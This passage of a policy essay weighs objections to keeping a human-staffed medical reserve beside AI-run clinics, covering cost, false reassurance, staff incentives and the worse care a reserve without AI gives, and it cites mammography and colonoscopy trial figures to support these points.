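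### Objections to keeping a reserve

The most obvious objection to the reserve is that the country may pay for it for decades and never need it. Suppose a 120-day failure would kill 20,000 people without the reserve and 10,000 with it. If the government values each life at $5 million, the reserve would save $50 billion, and it would be worth its cost if such a failure had more than a 2.4% chance of happening each year, or about once in 40 years. If such failures are much rarer, a smaller reserve would make more sense. The reserve could also pay for itself without ever opening, because a working alternative makes it easier for the government to refuse a bad offer from the AI-run clinics. Preventing a 2% price rise by those clinics would cover the reserve's cost.

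A reserve may also make people feel safer than they are. Politicians could cite 10,000 reserve beds to justify letting a single AI company take over every clinic, and nobody would find out that half the beds had no staff until the clinics closed. Surprise drills with published results would largely prevent this, provided that the inspector doesn't depend on the hospital or the minister. People should trust a reserve much less when it can't be tested realistically, for example when its purpose is to refuse to carry out a coup.

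Staff have an interest in keeping posts that the reserve doesn't need, as the firemen on American diesel trains did. The drills also help with this by showing which posts are unnecessary. The government could also pay reservists mainly for the days they practise, recruit openly, and review the size of the reserve every five years. None of this stops the staff from striking during an emergency, when they would have the most leverage. Supporters want people to have leverage of this kind, but a strike would harm patients.

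The hardest objection to answer is that a reserve gives some patients worse care. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. At those rates, a reserve that screened 100,000 women a year without AI would miss about 140 cancers a year that AI would have helped to find. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% (*Augmentation or erosion*). Neither trial measured whether fewer patients died.

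A good solution for mammograms is for the radiologist to read the images alone and write down a verdict, and for an AI system to check the images before the patient gets a result. The radiologist keeps practising and the patient still benefits from AI, although the hospital gives up most of the 44% cut in reading work that the Swedish trial achieved. The same method suits most diagnoses from images, test results or notes. It works less well for surgery, because a later check can't undo a surgeon's mistake. If robots become much safer than human surgeons, the reserve's surgeons will have to train mostly on simulators and treat only patients who knowingly volunteer, and the country will have to accept that in an emergency they would do worse than the robots they were standing in for.
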